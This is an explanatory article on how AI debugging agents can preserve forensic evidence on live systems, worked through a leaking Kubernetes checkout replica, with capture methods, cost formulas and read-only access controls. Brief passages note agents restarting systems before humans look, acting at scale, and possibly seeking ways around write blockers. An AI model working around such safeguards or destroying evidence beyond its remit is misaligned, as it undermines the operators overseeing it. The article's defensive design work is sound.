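# Preserving Evidence When AI Agents Debug Live Systems

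## What forensic rules ask for and what debugging agents do

A live system is software or infrastructure that serves real users while somebody examines it, such as a shop's payment service or the cluster of machines underneath it. On-call engineers used to investigate faults in live systems, and debugging agents now do part of that work. A debugging agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to find, and sometimes fix, such a fault. The harness is the program around the model that runs the tool calls, holds the permissions and keeps the logs.

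Repair and investigation often conflict. Restarting a stuck program usually gets it working again, but it also wipes the program's memory, which may have held the only trace of why it got stuck. Deleting old files to free space on a full disk can remove the log that recorded what filled it. Investigators of computer crime face the same problem. Digital forensics, the practice of collecting and examining computer data so that other people can rely on it, has had written rules about it for more than twenty years. Most of those rules also apply to debugging agents, though some need changing.

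### The debugging loop, and a leaking replica

An agent sees a live system mostly through telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and traces that the system emits. Logs are timestamped messages from a program, metrics are numbers sampled over time (memory in use, errors per second), and a trace records the path of one user's request from service to service. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, describes debugging as a loop of observing the system, guessing at causes and testing the guesses. An engineer can test a guess against what the system already shows, or change something and watch what happens. A debugging agent runs the same loop with tool calls.

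Deliberately changing a system to test it can alter the result of the next test. Google gives the example of turning on verbose logging during a latency problem. If latency then increases, nobody can tell whether the fault got worse or the logging slowed the system down.

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service runs as twelve replicas, which are identical running copies of a program, and a load balancer spreads customers' requests evenly among them. Replica 7 is leaking memory, meaning that it keeps claiming memory without releasing it. It has slowed down and started returning errors. The platform kills and restarts any replica that reaches its memory limit, and replica 7 will reach its limit in about ten minutes. An alert fires, and a debugging agent picks it up. The agent can read telemetry and restart replicas.

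Evidence is any state or record that helps to establish what happened and why. Most of it here is in replica 7: the objects filling its memory, the connections it holds open, and the last lines of a log that nobody has copied off the machine. All of this is volatile state, which a restart erases or the system soon overwrites. If the agent restarts the replica, the errors stop within seconds, but the leak probably starts again from zero, and the next investigator has only a healthy process to examine. The oddest clue is that eleven other copies of the same program are not leaking, and it is much harder to use without a leaking copy to compare them with.

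*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for this kind of work, describes a similar failure. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, the program stalls while it tries to free some, slow payments trigger retries from the checkout, and the extra traffic slows everything further. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, here the release. The alert is only a symptom. Restarting a copy of the service may reduce latency for a while but leaves the fault in place.

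A restart of that kind is a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not anyone knows the cause. Google's advice for a major outage is that "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority", though it adds that this does not rule out preserving evidence, such as logs, along the way. In the checkout case, an operator could tell the load balancer to stop sending customers to replica 7 and leave the process running. The other eleven replicas would then serve customers, and replica 7's memory would not be lost. This works only if those eleven have spare capacity, and replica 7 may stop misbehaving without traffic, but it destroys far less evidence than a restart does.

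### Four sets of forensic rules

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) is written for system administrators who have had a break-in, the forensic audience most like today's on-call engineers. It tells them to collect evidence before analysing it, to start with whatever will vanish soonest (the order of volatility), and not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting. They should change as little as possible, including easily overlooked details such as a file's last-access time, which the file system may update when a program reads the file. They should also keep dated notes of every step, if possible as an automatic transcript stored away from the evidence.

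Brezinski and Killalea also explain why people skip these steps. Returning a system to a known state, which they call the "easy option", had become quick, while archiving evidence had stayed hard. A platform that restarts replicas automatically can now take the easy option without a person.

*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for NIST, the US standards institute, expressly covers troubleshooting of operational problems as well as security incidents. Its forensic methods can therefore reasonably be applied to ordinary bugs. The guide splits the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. During collection, the analyst logs every step and tool in enough detail for another analyst to repeat the process, then compares digests (short fingerprints computed from the data) to confirm that the copy matches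 the original. If it is unclear whether anyone will need the evidence, the default is to preserve it. The guide also warns that turning on extra event recording, such as verbose logging, after an incident has begun can alter the evidence.

British police guidance is stricter in its wording. Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, sets out four principles for the Association of Chief Police Officers:

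1. No action by the police or their agents should change data that a court may later rely on.
2. A person who finds it necessary to access original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain the relevance and implications of what they did.
3. Investigators should keep a record of everything they did to the evidence, so that an outsider who follows the same steps arrives at the same result.
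4. The person in charge of the investigation has overall responsibility for compliance with the law and these principles.

In *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, Horsman describes these principles as among the most cited advice in digital forensics and asks whether they are still wholly valid after more than ten years with little change.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). It does not cover analysis. It defines acquisition as creating a copy of data within a defined set, which is plain enough to be useful for debugging. The standard lists four requirements for handling evidence, which Police1, a trade site for police officers, explains in everyday words. Auditability means documenting all actions, methods and tools. Repeatability means the steps can be run again, and reproducibility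 means another expert would reach the same conclusion. Justifiability means the examiner can explain and defend every choice.

### Three rules for a debugging agent

Without the parts about courts and police procedure, the four documents come down to three rules.

1. Capture before acting. To capture is to copy state to a place that later actions on the system cannot change. This comes before any action that might destroy the state.
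2. Avoid writes. A write is any action that changes the system under examination, whether or not anyone intended the change. A restart is a write, and so is a search that updates access times on ten thousand files.
3. Document each step. The record holds each action, its time, the tool, the result and who or what took the action, in enough detail for somebody else to check it.

For replica 7, this means the agent finishes copying the memory and the local log to separate storage before it uses the restart tool, and it works inside a harness that records every call and its result.

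The first two rules conflict a little, because copying the memory of a running process also affects that process. The copy may freeze the replica for some seconds, and if it is saved to the replica's own disk, it may displace other data. The forensic documents do not rule out copying memory for this reason. Brezinski and Killalea ask for changes to be minimised rather than forbidding them, and the second police principle exists because touching the original is sometimes unavoidable. The third rule makes these exceptions tolerable, because an investigator can allow for a known change but may mistake an unknown one for part of the fault.

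The police principles about competence and responsibility do not fit an agent, because a language model cannot testify in court or be held responsible for a lost log. Those duties fall on the people who give the agent its tools and permissions.

### Where debugging parts from forensics

Forensic rules work best on a seized disk. The investigator copies it, locks the original away and works on the copy, and a second expert can redo the examination years later. The ISO/IEC standard mostly lists devices of this sort, such as hard drives, phones, memory cards and cameras, though it also covers networked computers. The checkout service, by contrast, changes constantly as requests arrive, programs allocate and free memory, and new log lines replace old ones.

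A second engineer can therefore re-examine only what the agent captured. They can open the memory copy again, but they cannot query replica 7 as it was at five past two. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a debugging agent at Meta, describes the same difficulty for anyone judging an investigation afterwards. Evidence changes during an incident and telemetry may expire, so they have to reconstruct what was visible at the time.

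The purpose differs too. Forensic teams must assure a court that nobody tampered with the data, so they maintain a chain of custody, a record of who collected, held and handled each piece of evidence, and when. An engineering team needs to know enough to repair the service and stop the fault from recurring, and a lighter record will usually do for a memory leak. Incidents that look like a bug but turn out to be a break-in are harder, because the agent has already handled the evidence by the time anyone finds out. The default in Kent and colleagues, to preserve evidence when in doubt, matters most in these cases.

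Delaying a fix to collect evidence can lose money every minute on a live system, unlike with a laptop in an evidence locker. Suppose the shop takes 600 orders a minute, 50 of them pass through replica 7, and half of those fail. If copying the replica's memory takes two minutes, the shop loses about 50 orders if the replica keeps its share of the traffic, and close to none if the load balancer has already taken it out. Kent and colleagues note that taking a critical system offline for hours to copy its disks could cause substantial losses, and they want organisations to consider this trade-off in advance. For a debugging agent, this has to happen before the alert, in the tools and instructions it starts with. Fifty orders may well be worth losing if the alternative is the same leak every night for a month, but an agent that sees only tonight's error rate can't weigh that.

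### How much agents may do

*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) sorts Google's operations agents into five levels of autonomy, based on who investigates, who approves a change and who carries it out.

| Level | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitoring at most | Investigate, approve and carry out every change |
| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests | Approve and carry out any change |
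| L2, partial autonomy | Also carries out changes | Approve each plan before it runs |
| L3, high autonomy | Also approves its own changes, in specific and well-defined scenarios | Handle novel situations |
| L4, full autonomy | Plans and runs a series of actions until the system is stable, changing course when one fails | No required step within the incident |

The jump to L3 matters most for evidence because the restart can happen before any person has looked, while at L2 a person can still ask whether anyone has copied the memory of replica 7. Google already works at both levels. Its agent, AI Operator, has run on thousands of incidents. It acts alone on minor incidents but needs human approval for critical operations.

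Published research is more cautious. Zhao and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, examined 22 systems built on language models and rated each by what it did in its evaluation. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated with read-only access (permissions or tools meant to let an agent observe a system without changing it), and two could make changes. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison in production. The survey's scale also runs from L0 to L4 but does not line up with Google's. Its L2 is a read-only investigator, roughly Google's L1, and its L3 is close to Google's L2. So an "L2 agent" may be able to restart replicas on approval or unable to restart anything, depending on which scale is meant.

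Meta's Diviner is a read-only investigator in this sense and leaves mitigation to people. It runs several thousand investigations a month in response to alerts. Ghosh and colleagues report a median of 7 minutes to a first useful hypothesis and about 15 to a conclusion. In the cases they scored, Diviner found the exact root cause 45% of the time and a useful direction 60% of the time. Incidents in which it assisted took about half as long from detection to mitigation, though this comparison was observational. Diviner still missed the exact cause in more than half of the scored cases, so if an agent with that record could also restart systems, it would often destroy state that a later investigator still needed.

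Agents that can make changes have mostly shown their skill on test systems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SREGym, an earlier benchmark with one fault at a time, where the best diagnosis rate was 72.6% and the best mitigation rate was 78.5%. The two figures may come from different agents, but mitigation would be expected to score higher if services can recover without anyone understanding why they failed. The paper's own benchmark is harder, injecting about sixty overlapping faults into a running application in an hour and giving the agent 19 tools. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents rarely completed a repair while the fault was still active.

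That benchmark gives agents read-only tools for viewing alerts, metrics, logs, traces, the service map, the platform's state and source code, and other tools for restarting, scaling, rolling back and reconfiguring. Tian and colleagues penalise actions outside the affected services and forbidden operations such as reading protected secrets. They do not penalise restarting the faulty service, regardless of what was in its memory.

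### Why agents are likelier to lose evidence

A careless engineer can restart replica 7 as easily as an agent can. The reasons to worry more about the agent come from how agents work, not from any count of lost evidence, and the clearest reason is speed. A separate Google tool is allotted about two minutes to gather context for a new alert, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. An agent that works that fast and can also restart replicas could act before a paged engineer has logged in. If the first mitigation fails, AI Operator waits, investigates again and forms a new plan, and each round moves the system further from the state in which it failed. When it stops trying, it hands its full investigation history to a person. That history is useful, but it can't be used to recover replica 7's memory if nobody captured that memory before the first restart.

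The number of actions matters as well. Suppose each command or tool call has a 1 in 200 chance of destroying important evidence. An engineer who runs ten commands has about a 5% chance of losing evidence, and an agent that makes two hundred calls has about a 63% chance. (For n calls with chance p each, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.) These figures are invented, and real calls are neither independent nor equally risky, since a restart endangers far more evidence than a log search. But an error rate too low to notice in one engineer's shift can cause regular losses when an agent makes hundreds of calls.

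Agents also work in parallel. Brezinski and Killalea allow a team to spread collection across several machines, but they want it done step by step on any single machine. AI Operator runs several investigations at once and can start sub-agents for deeper analysis. Without coordination, one worker could be reading replica 7 while another restarts it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also warn that an agent's failures can reach further and spread faster than a human operator's. An engineer who suspects the whole checkout service may restart one replica to see whether it helps, while an agent can restart all twelve in the same minute and lose the healthy copies too. Even reading data at this speed can cause problems. Ghosh and colleagues found that generic agents can overload monitoring services designed for human-paced use and can mistake a failed query for proof that a symptom is absent.

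The same speed can also save evidence. Brezinski and Killalea recommend automating collection where possible, for speed and accuracy. In the checkout case, the platform will kill replica 7 in ten minutes whatever anyone does. An engineer who logs in after twelve minutes will find a new process with none of the old one's memory, but an agent can copy that memory in the first minute.

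## Capturing state before acting

Even an agent that starts work within a minute of the alert has to choose what to copy first, because copying takes time and some state will disappear in the meantime. Brezinski and Killalea recommend following the order of volatility, from the state that disappears soonest to the state that lasts longest. Their sample list has seven levels, but it describes a single machine from 2002, so it needs adapting to current systems.

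Suppose the shop runs its checkout on Kubernetes, a platform for running programs in containers. A container is a program packaged with its own files. Kubernetes wraps one or more containers in a pod and runs pods on machines called nodes. A program called the kubelet starts and stops the containers on each node. Replica 7 is a pod with one container.

| Level in the 2002 list | In the checkout service | What destroys it |
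|---|---|---|
| Registers, cache | The exact point each thread has reached | The next instant of running |
| Routing table, ARP cache, process table, kernel statistics, memory | Replica 7's memory and open connections | Any restart or kill; connections also close by themselves |
| Temporary file systems | Files the program wrote inside its container | Replacement of the container |
| Disk | Local log files, the node's own disk, attached volumes | Log rotation, cleanup, removal of the node |
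| Remote logging and monitoring data | Telemetry in a separate store, recent Kubernetes events | Expiry |
| Physical configuration, network topology | Settings, software versions, routing rules | The next edit or deployment |
| Archival media | Backups and old snapshots | Retention rules |

This order applies only roughly to a cloud service. Local logs can disappear sooner than temporary files, and some settings exist only in the memory of a running process.

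### How soon each kind of state disappears

How quickly a process's memory disappears depends on how the process ends. Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) timed this in *CUSTOS* with a test program using 256 MiB. The memory was gone about 9 milliseconds after a forced kill, and about 10 milliseconds after a request to exit when the program exited as requested. When Kubernetes forcibly deleted a pod, the memory stayed readable for about 2.1 seconds. It lasted about 30 seconds only when the pod used its whole grace period, the time Kubernetes allows for a clean exit. Copying the memory took about 65 milliseconds. A long grace period therefore doesn't protect the memory if the program exits promptly when asked. Replica 7 won't get a grace period, because Linux kills outright any container that exceeds its memory limit.

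In the same paper, Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested the capture-first rule directly by planting a secret in a container's memory. They lost the secret in all 1,000 trials when they started the memory copy and the kill at the same moment, and recovered it in all 1,000 when they delayed the kill until the copy had finished. They used a synthetic program on a single host, but the result probably holds for most real services because a larger program takes longer to copy but dies about as fast. Many harnesses let a model request several tool calls at once, so a debugging agent that requests a memory dump and a restart in the same step will usually get only the restart.

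Connections can disappear even sooner because they close on their own. In another of the paper's experiments, a simulated attacker opened a connection to a remote server and a detector triggered the capture. With one detector, the first capture contained the open connection in all 1,000 trials. With another, whose alerts arrived about a tenth of a second later, it contained the connection in 763. Routine snapshots every one or two seconds missed the connection every time, though they reliably caught data that had been in memory since the program started. A list of open connections is tiny, so an agent should save it before anything else.

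The kind of restart affects which files, logs and status records survive. If a container crashes, the kubelet normally starts a new container inside the same pod. The new container begins with a clean copy of its files, but the pod survives, along with some records about the container that died. The usual command for restarting a whole Kubernetes service replaces the pods, which deletes those records too. A tool labelled "restart" could do either, and an agent may not know which.

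One of the surviving records gives the reason, exit code and times of the container's last termination, but not of earlier ones. *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (Khan, 2026) reports 30 trials with pods that had too little memory, in which a second restart overwrote the record within about 90 seconds, sometimes within 15. Those pods crashed almost as soon as they started. Replica 7 fills its memory slowly, so its record would last until the next kill, perhaps hours later.

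Without this record, an agent can mistake a symptom for the cause. An early version of *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a diagnosis system built on language models, read the record only when somebody named a specific pod. In wider searches, the model lacked the record showing that Linux had killed a pod for exceeding its memory limit. It gave the cause as "CrashLoopBackOff", Kubernetes' label for a program that keeps dying and restarting, with a stated confidence of 0.8. The misdiagnosis stopped once the system collected the record in every search.

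Logs on the node have a size limit as well as a lifetime. According to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, which covers version 1.36, the kubelet by default keeps one terminated container with its logs, so a second crash removes the logs of the first. It keeps up to five log files per container, of 10 MiB each, and the standard log command returns only the newest file. If replica 7 writes 100 kB of logs a second, the five files hold about the last nine minutes, and the command shows less than the last two. Verbose logging at ten times that rate would cut the nine minutes to under one and delete the messages from when the leak began. If Kubernetes evicts the pod from its node, for instance because the node is short of disk space, it also deletes all of these logs.

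Events are short notices about what Kubernetes itself did, such as placing a pod on a node or failing a health check. Kubernetes keeps them for one hour by default, according to its *kube apiserver* reference for version 1.35, but operators can change this. AWS's *Advanced Kubernetes control plane configuration* gives a range of 10 to 60 minutes for Amazon's managed service, with a default of 60, and warns that deleted events cannot be recovered. OKD's *kubeapiserver operator openshift io v1* reference gives a range of 5 to 180 minutes for the community edition of Red Hat's OpenShift. With the one-hour default, an engineer who arrives at 9 a.m. to investigate a 3 a.m. restart will find no events from that night unless something copied them elsewhere.

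Telemetry in a separate store lasts longer, often weeks, but it includes only the data that reached the store. Metrics are sampled at intervals, so they can miss short events. *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up with the same main title, describes a pod that lived for six seconds and left no data in a monitoring system that sampled every 15 seconds. The last log lines before a kill may also be missing if the forwarding program had not yet sent them. Data on attached volumes is safer still, because those volumes outlive the pod. A node's own disk is often lost with the node, and cloud platforms routinely remove nodes when demand falls.

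Configuration comes near the end of the 2002 list, but in Kubernetes it sometimes belongs at the top. Programs often receive settings as environment variables, which Kubernetes sets only when the container starts. If an engineer later edits the shared settings, running copies keep the old values. In Khan's test, a feature stayed off in a running program after an edit had turned it on. If replica 7 started before such an edit and the other eleven started after it, the old value could be why only replica 7 leaks. Restarting replica 7 would then load the new value and stop the leak without revealing the cause.

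A recorder can continuously copy small records, such as settings and termination reasons, with little overhead. Khan's own tool watches Kubernetes for changes and saves each pod's memory limits, references to settings, and termination record as they occur. It used 8.8 MB of memory while twenty pods were crashing at once. If such a recorder is already running, an agent can use its first minute to capture the large, easily lost state that nothing else has copied.

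### Capture methods and their costs

| Method | What it records | How long it pauses the program | Sensitive data it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread dump | What each thread is doing or waiting for | Usually well under a second | Little, mostly function names |
| Heap dump | Every object in the program's main memory area, and which objects refer to which | Typically for the whole write: about 17 s for 8 GiB at 500 MB/s | Customer details, passwords and access tokens in use |
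| Container checkpoint | All memory of all processes in the container, open files, changed files | About 1.2 s for 8 GiB in a test by Srinivasan and Paramadilok | All of the above, possibly with encryption keys |
| Disk snapshot | The contents of a disk at one moment | Usually briefly or not at all | Everything stored there, including data unrelated to the fault |
| Log and event export | Messages, events and status records | Not at all | Whatever the program logged, often user names and addresses |

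Of the five, thread dumps give the most useful information for the effort when a program hangs. One dump shows where every thread is, and several taken a few seconds apart show which threads are not moving. They help little with a memory leak, which takes a heap dump to diagnose.

The heap is where a program keeps the data it creates as it runs. Languages such as Java have a standard feature for dumping it, and analysis tools can then show, for example, that three million abandoned shopping baskets fill most of the memory and that one cache still refers to all of them. The program has to be paused during the dump, or the objects would change while they are being copied. Replica 7's heap is 8 GiB (about 8,590 MB), so writing it to a disk that accepts 500 MB a second takes about 17 seconds.

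A pause of that length can trigger the platform's automatic repairs. With Kubernetes' default timing, the kubelet runs a health check every ten seconds and restarts a container after three consecutive failures. A 17-second pause fails at most two checks. A 20 GB heap would need 40 seconds, and the kubelet would kill the replica halfway through the dump. The operator has to relax the health check first, which is a write, though a much smaller one than a restart.

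Java's usual dump command first runs a garbage collection, which clears out objects the program no longer uses. Leaked objects survive this because the program still holds references to them. But if the fault comes from large numbers of short-lived objects, the collection deletes the evidence, so the agent has to choose the option that skips it. Java can also write a dump automatically when its heap is full, but if the container reaches its memory limit first, Linux kills the program before it can write anything.

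A container checkpoint is closer to the complete copy that forensic work ideally requires. It relies on CRIU, a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes, saves their state and lets them continue. The saved copy can later resume on another machine. *KEP-2008*, the Kubernetes design document for this feature, proposes it specifically for forensic work, so that an investigator can restore the copy in a sandbox and examine it while the original keeps running. An agent could therefore pause replica 7 for a second or two, then take the slow heap dump from the restored copy without delaying customers. The copy must have no network access, because it still holds working passwords and will try to reconnect to the shop's real database.

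The 1.2 seconds in the table isn't directly comparable to the 17 seconds for a heap dump, because Srinivasan and Paramadilok stopped timing once a complete file existed on the node, when the operating system may still have been holding much of it in memory. For their 256 MiB program, the copy took 65 milliseconds, but verifying it and getting it safely onto disk took about 1.2 seconds. Writing an 8 GiB checkpoint safely to a 500 MB/s disk still takes 17 seconds, but the main advantage is that the program can run for most of that time. CRIU can shorten the pause further by copying most of the memory beforehand and freezing the program only for the rest. This cut the freeze for 8 GiB of unchanging memory to about 0.1 seconds, but the freeze would be longer for a busy checkout.

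For programs without heap dumps, an older Linux tool called gcore writes out the memory of a single process. It was the slowest method in every configuration Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested, taking roughly 0.3 seconds for 1 GiB compared with 0.2 for CRIU, and its output cannot be used to restart a program. But gcore is widely available, and agents cannot yet rely on checkpoints. Kubernetes has enabled checkpoints by default since version 1.30, but they fail if the underlying software does not support them, and often if the container uses a GPU. Checkpointing at the node was unavailable on the managed cloud cluster that Srinivasan and Paramadilok tried. Checkpoints also need permissions that administrators normally keep to themselves. A team that plans to rely on checkpoints should try one on its own service before an incident.

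In January, Kubernetes (2026) announced a working group on checkpoints, whose aims include forensic use. *KEP-5823* (2026) extends checkpoints from single containers to whole pods, with a first trial version planned for release 1.37. The proposal also describes a problem with pausing a live pod. Other parts of the system may delete the frozen pod if Kubernetes reports it as unready, but if Kubernetes reports it as ready, customers' requests go to a program that cannot answer. An operator who has already taken the pod out of traffic avoids lost requests, but still has to make sure nothing deletes it.

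A checkpoint also takes up as much disk space as the container's memory plus its changed files, and Kubernetes by default stores it uncompressed on the same node. KEP-2008 warns that too many checkpoints can fill the disk and make the node unhealthy. Kubernetes may then evict pods from the node and delete their logs, so a careless capture of replica 7 could destroy evidence about other pods on the node. The checkpoint is also lost if the node is, so the agent has to copy it to separate storage before doing anything that could affect the node.

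The sensitive data deserves as much thought as the pause. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* page warns that a checkpoint writes everything in the program's memory to disk, including private data and possibly encryption keys, and that whoever owns the archive can read all of it. For a checkout service, that includes the names, addresses and payment details of whoever was shopping at the time. Brezinski and Killalea advise collecting too much rather than too little, but they also say the evidence should not give anyone access to data they would not normally see. With a debugging agent, that restriction should also cover the model and the company that hosts it. The harness can run the analysis tool and pass the model only a summary, such as object counts and sizes. For checkpoints, CRIU's documentation shows a companion tool, checkpointctl, that lists the processes, open files and memory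 size in an archive without restoring it.

### The first three minutes with replica 7

From the alert, replica 7 has about ten minutes. An agent that spent Diviner's typical seven on a first hypothesis before copying anything would have three left, so collection has to come before analysis. A sensible order is:

1. In the first five seconds, save the list of open connections, the pod's status and its recent events.
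2. Take three thread dumps, five seconds apart.
3. At about 0:20, take replica 7 out of the load balancer and give it half a minute to finish the orders it has already accepted.
4. At 0:50, start the heap dump. It finishes at about 1:07.
5. Copy the dump and all the local log files to separate storage, and compare digests. At 100 MB/s the dump takes about 86 seconds, so this ends a little after 2:30.
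6. Restart the replica, or keep it for study.

The agent captures the connections and thread dumps before taking the replica out of the load balancer because removing it also changes its state. Its connections close, its threads go idle, and the pattern that made it slow may vanish. Delaying the removal for these two quick captures causes about eight more orders to fail. The agent takes the heap dump after the removal because the leaked objects will still be there without traffic, and the pause then harms no customers.

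Removing one of twelve replicas cuts the service's capacity by about 8%, and each of the others must handle about 9% more. Leaving replica 7 in traffic loses 25 of the shop's 600 orders a minute. Removing it is better as long as the other eleven can serve more than 575 orders a minute, or a little over 52 each, up from 50 now. Most services have that much room most of the time. The checkout may not at the busiest hour of the year, and an overloaded service can fail far more orders than calculated here, because customers and programs retry.

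The operator can avoid even the 8% by starting a thirteenth replica first. In Kubernetes, the operator often only needs to change the label that marks replica 7 as part of the checkout service. Kubernetes then counts only eleven replicas, starts another, and leaves replica 7 running by itself. Srinivasan and Paramadilok cite a system by Jin and colleagues that automates this for suspected break-ins. It quarantines the pod, replaces it, and then copies the quarantined pod's memory and volumes.

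An isolated replica is more useful than a dump because engineers can still run new tests on it. If the dump points to the cache, someone can send replica 7 a few test orders and watch whether the cache grows. They can also compare the replica with a healthy one. The leak may continue and Linux will still enforce the memory limit, so the replica won't last indefinitely and the dump should come first.

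### How long a repair can wait

Sometimes there is no spare replica to set aside, and every second of capture is a second of outage. The question is then how much delay the evidence is worth, and a simple rule is to keep capturing only while the delay costs less than the expected value of what it saves. In symbols, the longest delay worth accepting is

t = (Δp × r × L) ÷ c

where Δp is how much the capture raises the chance of finding the cause, r is the probability that the fault comes back if nobody finds it, L is what a recurrence would cost, and c is the cost of a minute of downtime. The rule assumes that finding the cause leads to a fix that works.

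Suppose a dump raises the chance of finding the cause by 0.4, the fault has a 0.5 chance of returning, a recurrence would cost $60,000, and downtime costs $3,000 a minute. The evidence is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × $60,000 = $12,000, or four minutes of downtime. A 17-second heap dump costs $850 and a checkpoint that pauses the program for 1.2 seconds costs $60, both far less than the evidence is worth.

The whole capture can justify at most four minutes, and each further step must be worth the time it adds. Suppose the agent already has the heap dump, and a complete copy of the disk would take ten more minutes and add only 0.05 to the chance of finding the cause. The agent should skip the copy because it would be worth $1,500 and cost $30,000, even if the heap dump used only a fraction of the four minutes.

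Δp is the least reliable number, because estimating it requires knowing how often the team solved faults of this kind with a dump and how often without one, and incident records seldom contain that. The chance of recurrence, r, is also hard to judge before anyone knows the cause, although a memory leak in unchanged code will almost certainly return. Modest uncertainty in these two numbers changes the answer a lot. If Δp is between 0.2 and 0.6 and r is between 0.25 and 0.75, the justified delay ranges from one minute to nine. The other two figures have problems too, since the tenth minute of an outage may do more harm than the first as customers leave, and a fault that returns every night incurs L many times.

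The rule is still useful because it gives a clear answer in many real cases. A capture that takes seconds is worth doing under almost any plausible numbers, while one that takes hours is not worth doing during an outage. When a capture would take a few minutes, the answer depends on guesses that an agent is badly placed to make in the middle of an incident. It is better for the service's owners to set a limit in advance, such as 30 seconds for the checkout and ten minutes for the overnight reporting job, and for the harness to apply it. The calculation also leaves out any legal duty to preserve evidence, which a team cannot trade against lost sales.

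### The case for restoring service first

Many site-reliability engineers, the people who keep large services running, would object to any delay. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that "any delay in the mitigation is costly", and at Google they judge tools by the average time to mitigation. They credit one set of AI-assisted dashboards with cutting that time by about 44%. Engineers have good reason to put speed first, because an outage is certainly hurting customers now, while a memory dump only might prove useful later. Many outages also follow a recent release or settings change, which is recorded safely outside the affected system. An engineer who can see that errors began with the 14:00 release can roll it back and study the code later, without a dump.

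That works well for faults that leave evidence outside the process, but badly for faults like the one in replica 7, where eleven other copies of the same release are healthy and no recent change stands out. Average time to mitigation also doesn't account for lost evidence. Each quick restart improves the average, even if the leak returns the next night, so a team could report excellent figures for a month without ever fixing the fault.

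Restoring service quickly and preserving evidence conflict less than this suggests, because taking a faulty replica out of traffic is itself a mitigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list traffic draining among the standard actions open to Google's agents. In the formula, isolation brings c close to zero for as long as the other replicas can carry the load, which gives the agent time to collect evidence. Even if all twelve replicas hang at once, the agent can restart eleven immediately and keep the twelfth for examination. The shop recovers just as fast, with about 92% of its capacity until a replacement starts.

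Google's engineers also point out that draining has limits. It can be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk during a regional peak, when the remaining machines have no spare capacity. Some services have only one copy of a critical part, such as the main database, and for those the agent has to use the formula again. Thread dumps and a connection list take a second or two, and a checkpoint perhaps a few more, after which the agent should go ahead with the restart.

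Isolation can also be incomplete, because a load balancer only controls requests from customers. If replica 7 also collects jobs from a queue, it will keep collecting them, and if the fault makes it write wrong prices to the database, it will keep writing them. In that case, it is safer to freeze the whole container until the copy is in separate storage. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested this with a program that wrote constantly to disk. Compared with an unrestrained program over the same time, it wrote only about 12% less when they let it resume while the system was still storing the checkpoint, but 98% less when they kept it frozen. The hold lasted about 1.3 seconds in both cases.

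## Giving an agent read-only access

A copy of replica 7's memory is good evidence only if the agent hasn't already changed that memory. Investigators who examine seized disks connect them through a write blocker, a device between the disk and the computer that stops any command that could change the disk. This way they don't have to rely on their own care to avoid writes. No single device can do this for a live system, but several kinds of software can each block some of the changes.

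### The forensic write blocker

Starting a computer from a disk can change the disk. *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), a paper from NIST's forensic tool-testing project, reports which write commands nine operating systems sent to their disks. Windows XP Pro sent 967 during startup and 272 during shutdown, while two versions of DOS sent none.

A hardware write blocker sits between the computer and the disk, so every command reaches the blocker first. The blocker can forward the command, replace it with an equivalent one, answer it directly (for example, when the computer requests the disk's size) or block it.

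Deciding what counts as a write is hard. The NIST project's first proposal was to block all write commands, but some commands change a disk without having "write" in their names, including one that erases it. The commands also change over time, and of the 21 write commands in seven versions of a common disk standard, only four appear in every version. NIST's *Hardware Write Blocker Device (HWB) Specification* (2004) therefore defines a "modifying" operation broadly, as one that changes data, could change data or is a necessary step towards a change. The definition also includes operations that alter the disk's settings or how it appears to the computer, and any that the disk standard leaves undefined.

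In a presentation, NIST (2006) compared two ways to build a write blocker. A blocker that refuses known unsafe commands and allows the rest never prevents a read, but it also allows any write command introduced later. A blocker that allows only known safe commands stops every write, but it also blocks new read commands. For a debugging agent, a list of allowed actions is better, because a missing read usually causes some delay, while an unexpected write can permanently destroy evidence.

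The specification also requires a blocker to return the data the computer requests and to pass on any errors from the disk. However, some blockers report success for a write they have blocked, because certain operating systems lock up when a write fails. A harness shouldn't do this. If it blocked a restart of replica 7 and reported success, the agent would conclude that restarting doesn't help. A harness also shouldn't return an empty result for a blocked query, since agents at Meta sometimes took a failed query as proof that a symptom was absent.

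Two of the specification's assumptions do not hold for a live system. The first is that every change passes through the connection where the blocker sits. The checkout can be changed through Kubernetes, the database, the cloud provider's controls and many other connections, and it also changes by itself. The second is that everyone uses the equipment as intended, but a debugging agent may look for a way around an obstacle.

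### Where software can refuse a write

| Layer | What it stops | What still gets through | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials with read permissions only | Requests outside the granted permissions | Changes allowed by a permission that is broader than it looks | Whoever administers permissions |
| Database role that can only read chosen tables | Changes to those tables, whatever query arrives | Heavy queries, and any functions the role may call | Database administrators |
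| Read-only transaction | Most commands that change data | Temporary files, and some functions | The session itself, and so often the agent |
| Database replica | Changes to the replicated data | Ending other sessions, writing to other databases | Nobody from within a session, but a failover ends the protection |
| Snapshot on a separate machine | Any effect on the original | Nothing, if the agent has no route to the original | Whoever controls access to the original |
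| Read-only mount | Changes to files through that mount | Changes by any other route | An administrator of the machine |
| Typed tools with no shell | Actions for which no tool exists | Side effects of the permitted tools | Whoever maintains the tools |
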